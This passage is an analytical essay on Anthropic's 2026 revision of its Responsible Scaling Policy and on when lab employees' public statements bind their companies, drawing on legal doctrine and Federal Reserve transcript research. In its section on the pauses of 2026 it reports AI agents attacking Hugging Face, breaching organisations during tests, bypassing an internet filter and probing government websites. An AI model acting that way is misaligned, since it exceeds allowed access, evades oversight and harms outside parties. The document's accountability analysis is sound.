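Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He helped METR develop the idea for them in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He says the policies were meant to push companies to build safeguards in time, to try out measures that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. METR's 2023 introduction to the idea already suggested an exception for companies whose rivals rushed ahead.

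That history supports him, but a company using METR's exception was supposed to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this wording was written on the assumption that evidence of danger would be much clearer than it has turned out to be. In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that paused on such unclear evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm, and its rivals would gain.

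He also argues that the targets were unachievable. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then without a pause that might last years. A hard but achievable target had worked much better. He credits the policy with making Anthropic's models far more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The work needed help from busy teams all over the company, he says, and the RSP gave them a shared reason to provide it.

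His most serious argument is that the commitment distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Deciding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have meant a ruinous pause, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls. Removing the penalty should make it easier to report danger honestly. But if a company can't be trusted to assess its own models when the result could badly hurt it, another remedy is to have outsiders assess them. Wiblin had suggested that in 2024, and Joseph said he too would feel more comfortable with outside auditors, though none with the right expertise were yet established.

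### The critics' case

The LessWrong user aysja objected to Karnofsky's description of the change as a normal update to a document that Anthropic had always meant to revise. Aysja wrote that people expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but that few would have predicted it would remove the rule linking danger to a pause, and that some had chosen their careers because of that rule. Karnofsky replied that new kinds of projects often change beyond recognition, and that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who relied on those promises.

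In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the old rule. But he thinks the company broke promises that people relied on, and that future promises by any lab will be worth less as a result. He argues that a lab that means to hold back only if its rivals do should say so from the start. He also wants Anthropic to stop using the word "commitment" for things it may later decide against.

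Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks Anthropic was right to drop the commitment but broke a promise by doing so. He calls the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic should never have published it. He would like the company to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he thinks stopping only because of the RSP would look like self-sabotage by a company that had promised something foolish. He still holds Anthropic responsible, both because he thinks people who break promises should answer for it and because Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him the policy was binding.

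Habryka's position is consistent, because a person can be right to break a promise and still owe something to those who trusted it. It is harder to say what Anthropic owes, but admitting that it gave a false impression would be a start. Karnofsky has made that admission, accepting that Anthropic was responsible for people believing it had made a binding commitment.

Another commenter questioned whether it is enough to consider the effect of a pause once rivals are already racing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate so that nobody strikes first, even though retaliating afterwards would do no good. A credible promise to pause might likewise have changed how other labs behaved before any race began. Kydland and Prescott described this problem, and Kaplan's argument has a gap here because it covers only the later stage. But retaliation hurts the attacker, whereas a pause by Anthropic would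 probably please its competitors, so it is unclear why the prospect of one would have restrained them.

### The pause commitment and the seven tests

Anthropic partially passes the test of advance grounds. From at least version 2 of the RSP, it had named competition as a reason for lowering its safeguards. But it had also said what it would do in that case, and it never invoked the clause. Instead, it replaced the policy, while acknowledging that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others continued, had not yet arisen. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the RSP, but a general right to revise would excuse any change.

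Competition fails the test of new information as a reason for the change. Wiblin had put the problem to Joseph in detail in May 2024, and Karnofsky says that the poor prospects for regulation were old news by 2026. Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 is a better reason and passes the test, because it was new, particularly how long a model could stay in the grey zone between provably safe and provably dangerous. The evidence for this reason is partly private, since outsiders have mainly Karnofsky's word for the pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments.

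On the test of notice, Anthropic changed its commitment before any pause fell due, though possibly not long before. Two weeks earlier, it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that the risks were under control, and the level above had harder requirements. Karnofsky said that the last possible moment for the change might come relatively soon, and that waiting for it would have sent a worse signal.

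Staff had much more warning than the public. According to an employee quoted by Mowshowitz, discussion of something like version 3 was widely accessible inside Anthropic by January 2025, and drafts close to the final text had circulated for at least three months. The public version took effect on the day Anthropic (2026) announced it. Anthropic therefore narrowly passes the test on timing but fails the test on giving outsiders a chance to object.

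Whether Anthropic kept its aim depends on how broadly the aim is stated. The company still wants to reduce catastrophic risk, but it gave up its earlier, more specific aim of keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. A plan should be judged by its most specific aim, so Anthropic's commitment to pause fails this test.

Williams and Freund's comparison of the two policies is the clearest way to judge what the new one requires. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals didn't match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. If a model became able to automate AI research while Anthropic still couldn't protect it from state-backed thieves, the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop or invoke the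 escape clause. The new policy requires it to work towards its Roadmap goals and publish a report. If the report relies on how little risk Anthropic adds to what rivals already create, Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve it.

These duties are real, and the reports cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, which Williams and Freund call a meaningful step forward. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and an outsider must review a report only in narrow circumstances. The commitment to pause fails this test because the new policy requires much less of Anthropic in the case the old promise was made for.

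Anthropic did better at telling people about its decision and answering them, and earns a qualified pass. It published its reasons, and Karnofsky replied at length to critics, including hostile ones. But it doesn't seem to have sought objections from the wider public before the decision, and Karnofsky's request for specifics puts the burden on people who may not want to discuss their careers in public. The 11 companies that had adopted similar frameworks also relied on the policy, and Williams and Freund worry that some will now weaken theirs without adding anything in return.

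The last test concerns the people who made the decision. Under the policy, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors and, as Joseph explained, has no financial stake in Anthropic. That is better protection than leaving the decision to one executive. But the company stood to gain a great deal from the change, and so did many of those who argued for it. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. None of this shows that his arguments are wrong, and he disclosed the internal pressures that critics now cite. The directors' and trustees' reasoning isn't public, so the result of this test remains uncertain.

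On the three tests that matter most for a commitment, Anthropic did reasonably well in how it treated the people who relied on the commitment, poorly on the replacement, and in between on notice. By the definition used here, it abandoned the commitment, but it did so openly and for several reasons, some of them good. Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively, but came to prefer this to leaving in place a promise that Anthropic wouldn't follow, or using the escape clause and arguing that its models added little risk. Their comparison shows that abandoning the commitment in 2026 may have been the best option left, though Anthropic had still made a mistake by inviting people to rely on it.

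### The pauses of 2026

In defending version 3, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any leading AI company would unilaterally pause or slow its work by a significant amount because of this sort of policy. Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some of their work.

OpenAI's first pause followed a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) concluded that a swarm of its own agents (AI systems that act with some independence) had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI afterwards spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) aimed at deployment for its latest models. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) added that OpenAI had kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

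At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

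OpenAI went further in September 2026. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, September 2026) links the decision to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, which left the length of the pause open.

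These events count against the general idea that a leading lab can't stop any of its work while its rivals continue. They are weaker evidence against Karnofsky's claim, which was about significant pauses caused by a policy. The main pauses covered only some kinds of work and followed break-ins or escapes, and those whose length is known lasted weeks. A lab whose systems have just attacked another company has legal and commercial reasons to stop, apart from any safety policy.

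The closest thing to a counterexample came on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cyber abilities. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). That level comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of the RSP, so a policy threshold did coincide with a pause. But the pause came less than a month after the Hugging Face attack, and the policy's effect is hard to separate from the attack's. The pause was also limited, and OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September.

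Karnofsky's prediction has therefore held so far, though OpenAI's open-ended pause in September could still test it. Mowshowitz has promised to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant sacrifice, and a few weeks without some training environments probably doesn't qualify. It would also be hindsight to fault Anthropic for not foreseeing the summer's incidents when it made its decision in February. But in 2026 the labs mostly paused after their models had broken into somebody else's computers, and the old commitment was meant to prompt a pause earlier, when Anthropic's tests showed that its safeguards were falling behind.

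## When a researcher's words bind the company

When Nick Joseph said that Anthropic should pause if its safeguards fell behind, he was giving his opinion of a policy the company had already published, so people could hold Anthropic to it without relying on his words. Many other beliefs about labs' safety plans aren't based on a published policy. People picked them up from podcasts, forum comments and private conversations with staff, and if the plan changes, the company can reply that the employee was only speaking personally.

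A company has made a commitment only if someone with the power to stop the work has told outsiders they can rely on it. If a researcher says, "I think we'd stop if the tests went badly," they are stating a belief. If the company carries on anyway, the researcher was wrong about their employer, but nobody has broken a promise. If the researcher says instead, "Management has decided to stop if the tests go badly," they are making a factual claim about the company, and they could be honestly mistaken because they weren't at the meeting. Even a sincere researcher can only report such a commitment, and their sincerity doesn't create one if management never made it.

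In conversation, people say "we'd stop" to mean any of these, so a listener needs other evidence to tell which one they heard.

### What adds weight to a statement

A speaker's role matters because it determines what they can know and decide. Joseph ran training at Anthropic, so he could explain with authority how his team treated the RSP and could refuse to start a training run, but he couldn't commit the board to a years-long pause. Control over resources matters for the same reason. Leike didn't control OpenAI's chips. If he had mentioned the 20% figure and the company hadn't announced it, listeners would have had only a team leader's account of what his superiors had told him.

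The word "we" doesn't reliably show that a researcher is speaking for the company. It can mean a team, a company, the industry or humanity, and speakers often switch between these within one answer. "I think" is a better guide, because someone who changes from "we" to "I think" is usually giving a personal view.

Some employees attach a disclaimer. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment stress-testing, states on his forum profile that his posts don't represent the company's positions or policies. That is a good reason not to treat his guesses and arguments as Anthropic's, but if he quotes Anthropic's policy, it is still Anthropic's policy. Someone who reads a single comment may never see the profile, and the profile doesn't show whether he had added the disclaimer by the time he wrote the comment.

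A written policy binds the company, and an employee's words that match it only help to interpret it. If an employee goes further than the policy, listeners should treat the extra part as personal unless the company confirms it. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that it may not discover some of a model's abilities until after release, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. An employee who told a podcast audience that testing would catch every dangerous ability before release would be promising more than the company does.

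A company can also adopt an employee's statement afterwards, for instance by repeating a figure from the interview in its own publicity. Sharing a link to the episode is a weaker sign, since the company may want the attention without agreeing with everything said in it.

Silence is the hardest sign to interpret. No lab can correct every mistaken forum post, so silence alone means little. It means more if the company knew what people believed, could easily have corrected them, and gained from their mistake. For example, if recruits keep arriving with the same wrong idea of the safety policy, somebody involved in hiring will have noticed.

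### What Schulman said about an early AGI

John Schulman's interview with Patel in May 2024 shows how little of a long answer may bind the company. Schulman co-founded OpenAI and led post-training, which teaches a model trained to imitate internet text to behave like an assistant. He said the company was releasing the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. OpenAI published it on 8 May, so he and Patel probably spoke before then.

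The date matters because Schulman gave the interview as head of post-training and got a new job soon afterwards. Leike resigned in mid-May, and by the time Schulman left in August, he was overseeing OpenAI's safety efforts as head of alignment science, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. It would be unfair to fault him for not having prepared for a post he didn't hold at the time of the interview, though people who read the transcript in late May naturally looked in it for the new safety chief's plan.

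The idea that Schulman had a dated plan came from the host, Patel, who put "plan for 2027 AGI" in the episode's title and called one chapter "Plan for AGI 2025". Schulman did not predict AGI for either year.

| What Schulman said | Kind of statement | Whose it was | Effect of his leaving OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI came much sooner than expected, "we would definitely want to be careful" and "might want to slow down a little bit" | Tentative conditional plan | OpenAI's, as he understood it | None, though OpenAI has very little to answer for |
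| Being careful might mean not training a smarter model, isolating it during training, or limiting how widely OpenAI deployed it | Suggestions, introduced with "maybe" | His own | OpenAI owes nothing on them unless it adopted them |
| The larger developers would probably need to agree on limits | Opinion | His own | None |
| AGI wouldn't come within a year, but "it could be two or three years" | Forecast | His own | None; he still answers for it |
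| AI would replace him at his job in "maybe five years" | Forecast | His own | None; he still answers for it |
| OpenAI was releasing the Model Spec | Report of what the company was doing | OpenAI's | None; OpenAI answers for the document |

In the first row, "definitely" applies to being careful and "might" applies to slowing down. A critic who applied "definitely" to slowing down would attribute to Schulman a firm promise he never made.

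His "we" also changed meaning. When Patel asked what the companies would be waiting for during a pause, Schulman said, "We could pause further training. We could pause deployment." He had just said that everyone would need to agree on limits, because otherwise each company would try to stay ahead and might compromise on safety, so "we" meant the large developers acting together. Out of context, the quote looks like an offer from OpenAI, but he didn't say that OpenAI would pause alone, and his reasoning suggests he doubted that a solo pause would work.

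His use of "you" was similarly ambiguous. Patel asked what OpenAI was tracking, or would track, when it trained models on long tasks, so that it would notice a sudden jump in ability. Schulman replied that "you would want to have a lot of evals" (tests of a model's abilities and behaviour) running during training. Shortly before, he had said "you'd want" close monitoring of deployed systems and several layers of protection. This is sensible advice, but an interviewer would have to ask again to find out whether OpenAI was already doing any of it.

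Schulman said he hoped companies would keep releasing slightly better systems, with safety improving in step, so that they could slow down if things began to look "a little bit scary".

Some of his forecasts are easier to check than others. He attached no probability to "could be two or three years," so he won't have been wrong even if AGI doesn't exist in 2027. He gave the five-year figure when asked for his median estimate, the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late, and people can check it in 2029. He also said that within a year or two models might carry out a whole coding project from high-level instructions. That forecast turned out well, and a fair account of the interview should include it.

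Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024. He told colleagues that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that a lack of support wasn't why he was leaving, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024). Fortune (2025) reported that by February 2025 he had moved to a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief.

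His opinions and forecasts remained his own when he left, and didn't become those of Anthropic or Murati's company. Anything he had said on OpenAI's behalf still applied to OpenAI, because a company can't cancel a commitment by losing the person who announced it. In this case, that leaves OpenAI with a duty to be careful and a possibility of slowing down. His departure is poor evidence that OpenAI had dropped either. His parting note was friendlier about OpenAI than Leike's three months earlier, but neither man wrote about what the company would do if AGI arrived early.

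### What Anthropic's employees said about the RSP

The dispute over the RSP involves more statements, and much firmer ones. Oliver Habryka says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. He says they told him to hold Anthropic to the policy's thresholds, and that some said the company was aiming to protect its models from state-backed hackers and would pause if it couldn't.

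Habryka had doubted that such protection was achievable, and he told employees that he expected Anthropic to change the requirement before having to meet it. They answered that he should defer to Jason Clinton, the company's security chief, who they said believed Anthropic was on track. Their answer is third-hand evidence of what Clinton thought, but it is better evidence of how confidence spreads inside a company, because employees who couldn't judge the question themselves were repeating the view of the person whose job it was.

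Most of those conversations were private, but Hubinger's side is in writing. In 2023, a critic wrote on a forum that the RSP didn't make clear under what conditions Anthropic "would actually pause". Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. He quoted the sentence in which Anthropic committed to pausing or delaying, and listed the safeguards it had to have in place first.

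Habryka objected that the security conditions were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it liked, so they would never force it to stop. Hubinger conceded that this made the commitment to pause relatively weak, but argued that Anthropic would have to wait if a model reached the threshold before the list was complete, and that it had therefore "already committed to a scaling pause under certain circumstances". In March 2024 he described the company's strategy as writing commitments that would keep it from contributing to catastrophic risk, then scaling "only within the confines of the RSP".

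After Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in 2026, Habryka cited the 2023 exchange as an example of what employees used to say. Hubinger answered that he had been responding to a claim that the text was unclear. He said the text was clear, and that whether Anthropic might later change it was a different question. He added that he had always said the value of such policies depended on governments turning them into regulation, and that he now thought this was extremely unlikely.

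Habryka replied by imagining a website owner who tells a worried user that the privacy policy plainly forbids sharing private messages. A week later, the owner uses an amendment clause to change the policy and shares the messages. The owner described the policy accurately, but the user wanted to know what would happen to their messages. Habryka pointed out that the original critic had likewise asked when Anthropic would "actually" pause. He and Hubinger had also set up a play-money market on whether a pause would happen, with no exception for a change of policy.

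Hubinger has a point about the narrow question. He was quoting real text, and Habryka's main objection in that exchange was that the conditions were too easy to meet, not that Anthropic would delete them. The privacy example is also harsher than the facts warrant, since Anthropic kept its commitment for more than two years and had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But most people who ask what a company has committed to want to know how it will behave. An employee who tells them, with some scorn, that the answer is in the text encourages them to rely on that text. If the right to amend was important to Hubinger's understanding of the commitment, one sentence mentioning it would have prevented most of the later argument.

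Anthropic isn't necessarily responsible for everything Hubinger wrote. His interpretation of the policy was his own, and his comments are useful mainly as evidence of how a well-informed employee presented it to sceptics. But Anthropic itself made the promise, using the word "commit" in a document it published, so the disclaimer on his profile doesn't affect that promise.

Karnofsky asked critics for specifics about such promises, saying he had mostly seen people quote Hubinger and couldn't recall coming across any himself. His request is reasonable, because Habryka has given only a rough count and the gist of what he heard. Apart from Hubinger's comments, Habryka hasn't given names, dates or exact words, and he is one witness who was already arguing with the company. But Karnofsky's not recalling any promises is weak evidence against them, since employees had little reason to reassure a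 man who had helped invent these policies, and he joined Anthropic full-time only in 2025.

Habryka says people in the field often told him that it was important for American labs to beat China. When he answered that China would steal the models, they replied that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. If he remembers correctly, people who had never worked at the company relied on the assurances in making their plans. But he can't show how many people reasoned this way, or what they would have done otherwise.

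A dozen similar statements are also stronger evidence than one. A single employee who calls a policy binding may just be optimistic, but if most employees do, they probably learned it at work. Anthropic could check this more easily than anyone else, by looking at what it told new staff about the RSP in 2023 and 2024. Publishing that material would answer Karnofsky's question better than searching for old conversations.

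### The claim that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier

There is almost no written record of an older set of assurances. Several people believed that Anthropic had promised not to push the capability frontier, meaning it wouldn't release a model more capable than any its competitors had already released. When it released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and described the model as advancing the frontier, they accused the company of breaking its word.

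Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, got the impression from talking to Dario Amodei that this was company policy. He mentioned it online, but the post has since disappeared and is known from other people's accounts. The writer Gwern Branwen says he discussed the subject with Amodei in late October 2022 and understood much the same thing. By his account, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones and let someone else go first.

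Some employees later said that this had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been the company's general approach for a time. Hubinger, who joined in 2023, said he had talked regularly with senior staff before then and had never heard any of them say it. He thought people had honestly misunderstood the story as they passed it on. Another employee reportedly said the idea had been widespread in 2022. Hubinger answered that staff had talked about thinking carefully before releasing models, but as a matter of strategy rather than as a commitment.

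Anthropic's published writing fits either account. In a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, the company said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The statement describes what Anthropic had done and suggests a cautious attitude, but makes no promise about later models. A reader who had already heard about a policy from Amodei could easily take it as confirmation.

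A recording of Gwern's conversation with Amodei would show whether Amodei said "we won't release" or "we don't plan to release at the moment", and whether Gwern asked how long the approach would last. It would also show whether they were discussing training powerful models or only releasing them. On Gwern's account, training a model like Claude 3 Opus was allowed but releasing it first was not, so an accurate quotation could determine whether there was a commitment to break.

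But it wouldn't reveal what Amodei privately intended, what he told Moskovitz on another occasion, or whether Anthropic's other founders had agreed to the policy he described. And if he did announce a firm plan, people would still have to decide whether changing it was justified. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about a month after the conversation Gwern describes, and the launch brought many more companies into the race. That could be a good reason to revise an intention to hold back, but it would be a much weaker excuse for breaking a promise made to win someone's investment.

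The two disputes are connected. Habryka says that when he asked employees about the frontier claims, they told him those might have been vague, but the RSP was an explicit commitment. If so, they used the written policy to restore trust that an unwritten one had damaged, and the later change to the written policy did more harm as a result.

### What courts would ask

Courts have long decided when a company is responsible for what someone said in its name. Few people will sue over a podcast, but the legal rules help separate the company's share of responsibility from the speaker's.

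Under the rule of apparent authority, a person can bind a company without its permission if the company led outsiders to reasonably believe that the person had permission. Suppose a car dealer makes someone sales manager and privately forbids them to give discounts. If the manager agrees to a lower price with a customer who doesn't know about the ban, the dealer will usually have to honour that price. The manager can't create this authority just by claiming it, because the customer's belief has to come from something the dealer did.

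The same test works well for interviews. OpenAI introduced Leike as a leader of Superalignment and published the computing promise, so outsiders had good reason to believe him about it. It also let Schulman appear in public as the head of post-training. Listeners could reasonably trust him on how OpenAI trained its models, but they had no similar reason to think he could commit the company to an industry-wide pause.

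According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American agency law, a company can also be liable for staying silent if it knows that outsiders wrongly think someone is acting for it and may act on that belief, but takes no reasonable steps to tell them. If Anthropic knew that investors had mistaken a loose strategy for a promise and didn't correct them, it would be in a similar position morally.

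The comparison fails because these rules govern transactions. The customer wanted a car and agreed to a price. A researcher who turned down another job because of the RSP has something close to a bargain with Anthropic, but most people who hear an interview have given the company nothing. People a dangerous model might harm may never have heard of the speaker, yet they have at least as much at stake.

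Courts also ignore puffery, meaning vague boasts that no sensible person would rely on. In 2017, a federal appeals court ruled against shareholders who had sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive resigned for breaching the company's publicised ethics code. The court reasoned that such a code expresses aspirations and doesn't guarantee that everyone will follow it. Courts would probably treat "Safety is our top priority" the same way.

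A precise offer can bind a company. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, an English case decided in 1892 and 1893, a company had advertised £100 for anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. It argued that this was mere puff. The judges disagreed, partly because the advertisement also said the company had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. The computing promise served a similar purpose for OpenAI, since Leike pointed to it as a sign that the company was serious.

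Applying the puffery rule to safety plans rewards vagueness, because a lab can be held to a figure it names but not to warm talk about responsibility. The rule is also based on the assumption that people discount sales talk, but they may not discount a scientist who sounds worried and sincere, even if the scientist is just as vague.

The closest legal match to a recorded plan is the American safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which Congress created in 1995 to protect companies from some investor lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. It covers management's plans as well as its predictions, and has a special provision for speech. The speaker has to say that the statement is forward-looking and that results could differ materially, and direct listeners to an easily available document that explains why. Even without the warning, investors generally can't win unless they prove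 the speaker knew the statement was false or misleading. To hold the company responsible in that case, they have to show that an executive officer made or approved the statement with that knowledge.

Guests could give a similar warning, such as "This is our current plan, we may change it, and the policy on our website sets out when." It would take a few seconds and would have helped in several of the conversations described here. But the safe harbour is too generous a standard for excusing labs. It exists to encourage companies to share forecasts with investors, who can weigh the warning and invest elsewhere. A lab could attach the same warning to every safety promise and keep none of them. The provision also covers only companies that already file regular reports with the US securities regulator, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did when Leike, Schulman and Joseph gave their interviews.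 It excludes statements made in connection with a company's first sale of shares to the public.

In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, had said in a registration statement (an S-1 is one type) that it believed its contracts were lawful. Investors sued after the government accused it of taking kickbacks. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is legal without having consulted a lawyer, or after its lawyers have advised the opposite. The company needn't mention every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's when the senior lawyers all approved.

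This is the most useful of the legal tests for interviews because it depends on what the opinion was based on. Employees told Habryka, for example, that Anthropic was on track to keep out state-backed hackers. If the security chief thought so and had studied the problem, the employees had a fair basis for saying it, and their optimism was merely mistaken. If the company's leaders had already concluded that it was impossible, the assurance was misleading even though the employees believed it. Karnofsky has since said he saw no plausible way to do it in time without something like a long pause. The date when Anthropic's leaders reached that view isn't public.

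The Court carefully limited its reasoning, though, by relying on the fact that registration statements are formal documents, in which investors don't expect the offhand judgements of daily life. Podcasts are full of such judgements. A guest who has read the transcript and left a sentence in has some responsibility for it, but much less than a company has for a document that its lawyers checked line by line. The test also assumes that the speaker knows the missing facts, but a lab employee may be sincere and unaware of facts that the leaders know. The duty to speak up then falls on the leaders. The rule in *Omnicare* protects people who buy shares, whereas California's newer rule on false statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to investors.

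Anthropic's share sale, reportedly set for 16 November 2026, brings the company within these rules for the first time. It also gives outsiders a filing to compare with what the company's leaders say. In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow the growth in what their most advanced models can do. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* says the filing commits the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, but does not commit it to slowing down unless the rest of the industry does. If that reading is right, even a chief executive can publicly argue for much more than his company has promised to do alone.

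### How much a lab should answer for

A lab can fairly object to answering for every hopeful remark its employees make. Employees disagree, and if each of them could bind the lab, the most optimistic would set its policy without anyone having chosen them to. Many of the remarks come from arguments on forums or at social events, where listeners know they are talking to an individual. Schulman was thinking aloud about a situation he considered unlikely within the year, so it would be unreasonable to treat each safeguard he introduced with "maybe" as OpenAI's commitment to the public.

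But a lab that can disown all such remarks benefits from them without being bound by them. Recruits accept jobs, investors provide money and critics hold back partly because of what staff tell them. Employees are often more persuasive than official statements because they put their own reputations behind what they say. If the company later replies that only the published text counted, and that it could always change that text, the people who trusted its staff can complain only to the staff.

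The fairest way to divide responsibility is by what the company itself did. The company should answer fully for what it published and for what it sent people to say about work they led. It should also answer for a mistaken belief that it knew about and profited from, even if no executive ever stated it. Speakers alone answer for their other remarks, and the company owes outsiders only an honest reply if they ask whether it agrees.

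After an interview, a journalist or outside researcher can send the lab the two or three sentences people are most likely to rely on and ask whether it stands by them, even if no promise has been broken. If the lab said yes in writing, the employee's account would become the company's own. If it said no, people would at least be warned before they changed jobs or invested because of what the employee said. A refusal to answer wouldn't prove that the lab had accepted the employee's words, but the lab could no longer claim that it didn't know what people had heard.

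## Whether scrutiny makes lab staff less candid

Using old recordings to hold labs to account could make future recordings less informative. This would be a chilling effect, in which people say less or speak more vaguely because they fear how others will use their words. A lab that has to answer written questions after every interview may also decide to give fewer interviews.

Scrutiny can also make people more careful about accuracy. A guest who expects someone to check a claim may check it first and leave it out if it's false. Guests could promise less because they are being more careful or because they are being less candid, so a fall in the number of promises wouldn't by itself show that they had become less candid.

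### How scrutiny changes what a guest says

Suppose a researcher can tell a podcast audience either that outside testers will check her lab's next model by June, or only that the lab takes outside testing seriously. In this invented example, the lab gains 10 units of trust from the specific statement and 3 from the vague one. The testing plan has a 30% chance of changing, and the lab would lose 30 units if it were publicly criticized for breaking a promise. A third of such changes would have no good reason.

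| How critics treat a changed plan | Expected cost of being specific | Net value of being specific | Net value of being vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| They call every change a broken promise | 30% × 30 = 9 | 1 | 3 |
| They criticise only changes without a good reason | 10% × 30 = 3 | 7 | 3 |

The researcher has a reason to be vague only if critics treat every change as a broken promise. Even then, she could ask colleagues before the interview whether the lab has booked the testers. If that halved the chance of the plan changing, the expected loss from being specific would fall to 4.5, and the specific statement would again be worth more, at 5.5.

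A guest who fears being quoted can decline the interview, speak vaguely or repeat lines the company has approved. Refusals are the hardest to study because they leave no transcript. Approved lines are easier to notice because several employees will use nearly the same words.

Lab staff can promise less without being less candid. When Schulman told Patel he had no good answer about what everyone would be waiting for during a pause, he promised almost nothing but was unusually frank. If he had expected critics to mock the admission for years, he might have given a confident answer about working with governments instead. Listeners would have learned less from that answer, even though it would have sounded more like a plan.

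### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence on how people react to a public record comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates. Its staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes. Most members thought no full record existed, but the staff had kept typed transcripts for years. Alan Greenspan, the committee's chairman, disclosed this to Congress in 1993, and the committee agreed to publish the transcripts with a delay of about five years. Economists can compare what members said when they thought the discussion was private with what they said once they knew the public would read it.

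Greenspan had warned that publication would reduce the record to "bland pronouncements", a remark that Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2014) quote in an early draft of their study of the committee. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested a version of this worry. They first modelled committee members who care about their careers and compared the members' incentives to disagree in public and in private. They then used the transcripts to record whether members voiced disagreement during the discussion, which is more revealing than the official votes, which were already public before 1993.

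Members became less likely to voice disagreement after they learned about the transcripts. But the economy and Greenspan's standing also changed during the 1990s, and members may have had less to disagree with him about. Comparing the committee before and after 1993 can't fully separate these explanations.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, dealt with part of this problem by comparing changes among newer members with changes among experienced ones, a method called difference-in-differences. Newer members have less established reputations, so publication should affect them more. The comparison cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as a calmer economy. As an invented example, suppose new members raised four subjects per meeting before 1993 and seven afterwards, while experienced members went from five to six. Subtracting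 the experienced members' increase of one from the new members' increase of three gives an effect of two.

Hansen and colleagues measured what members talked about with software that groups words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic. They found evidence of both effects. When members discussed the state of the economy, the newer members covered more topics and used more figures, which suggests they had prepared better. When the discussion turned to what the committee should do, the newer members joined in less and kept closer to Greenspan's topics.

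Hansen and colleagues call the first effect discipline and the second conformity. They compared the two by measuring each member's influence, meaning how much others later talked about the topics that member had raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, which suggests that discipline outweighed conformity. This is a reason to doubt Greenspan's prediction, though a member can influence a discussion without improving the decision.

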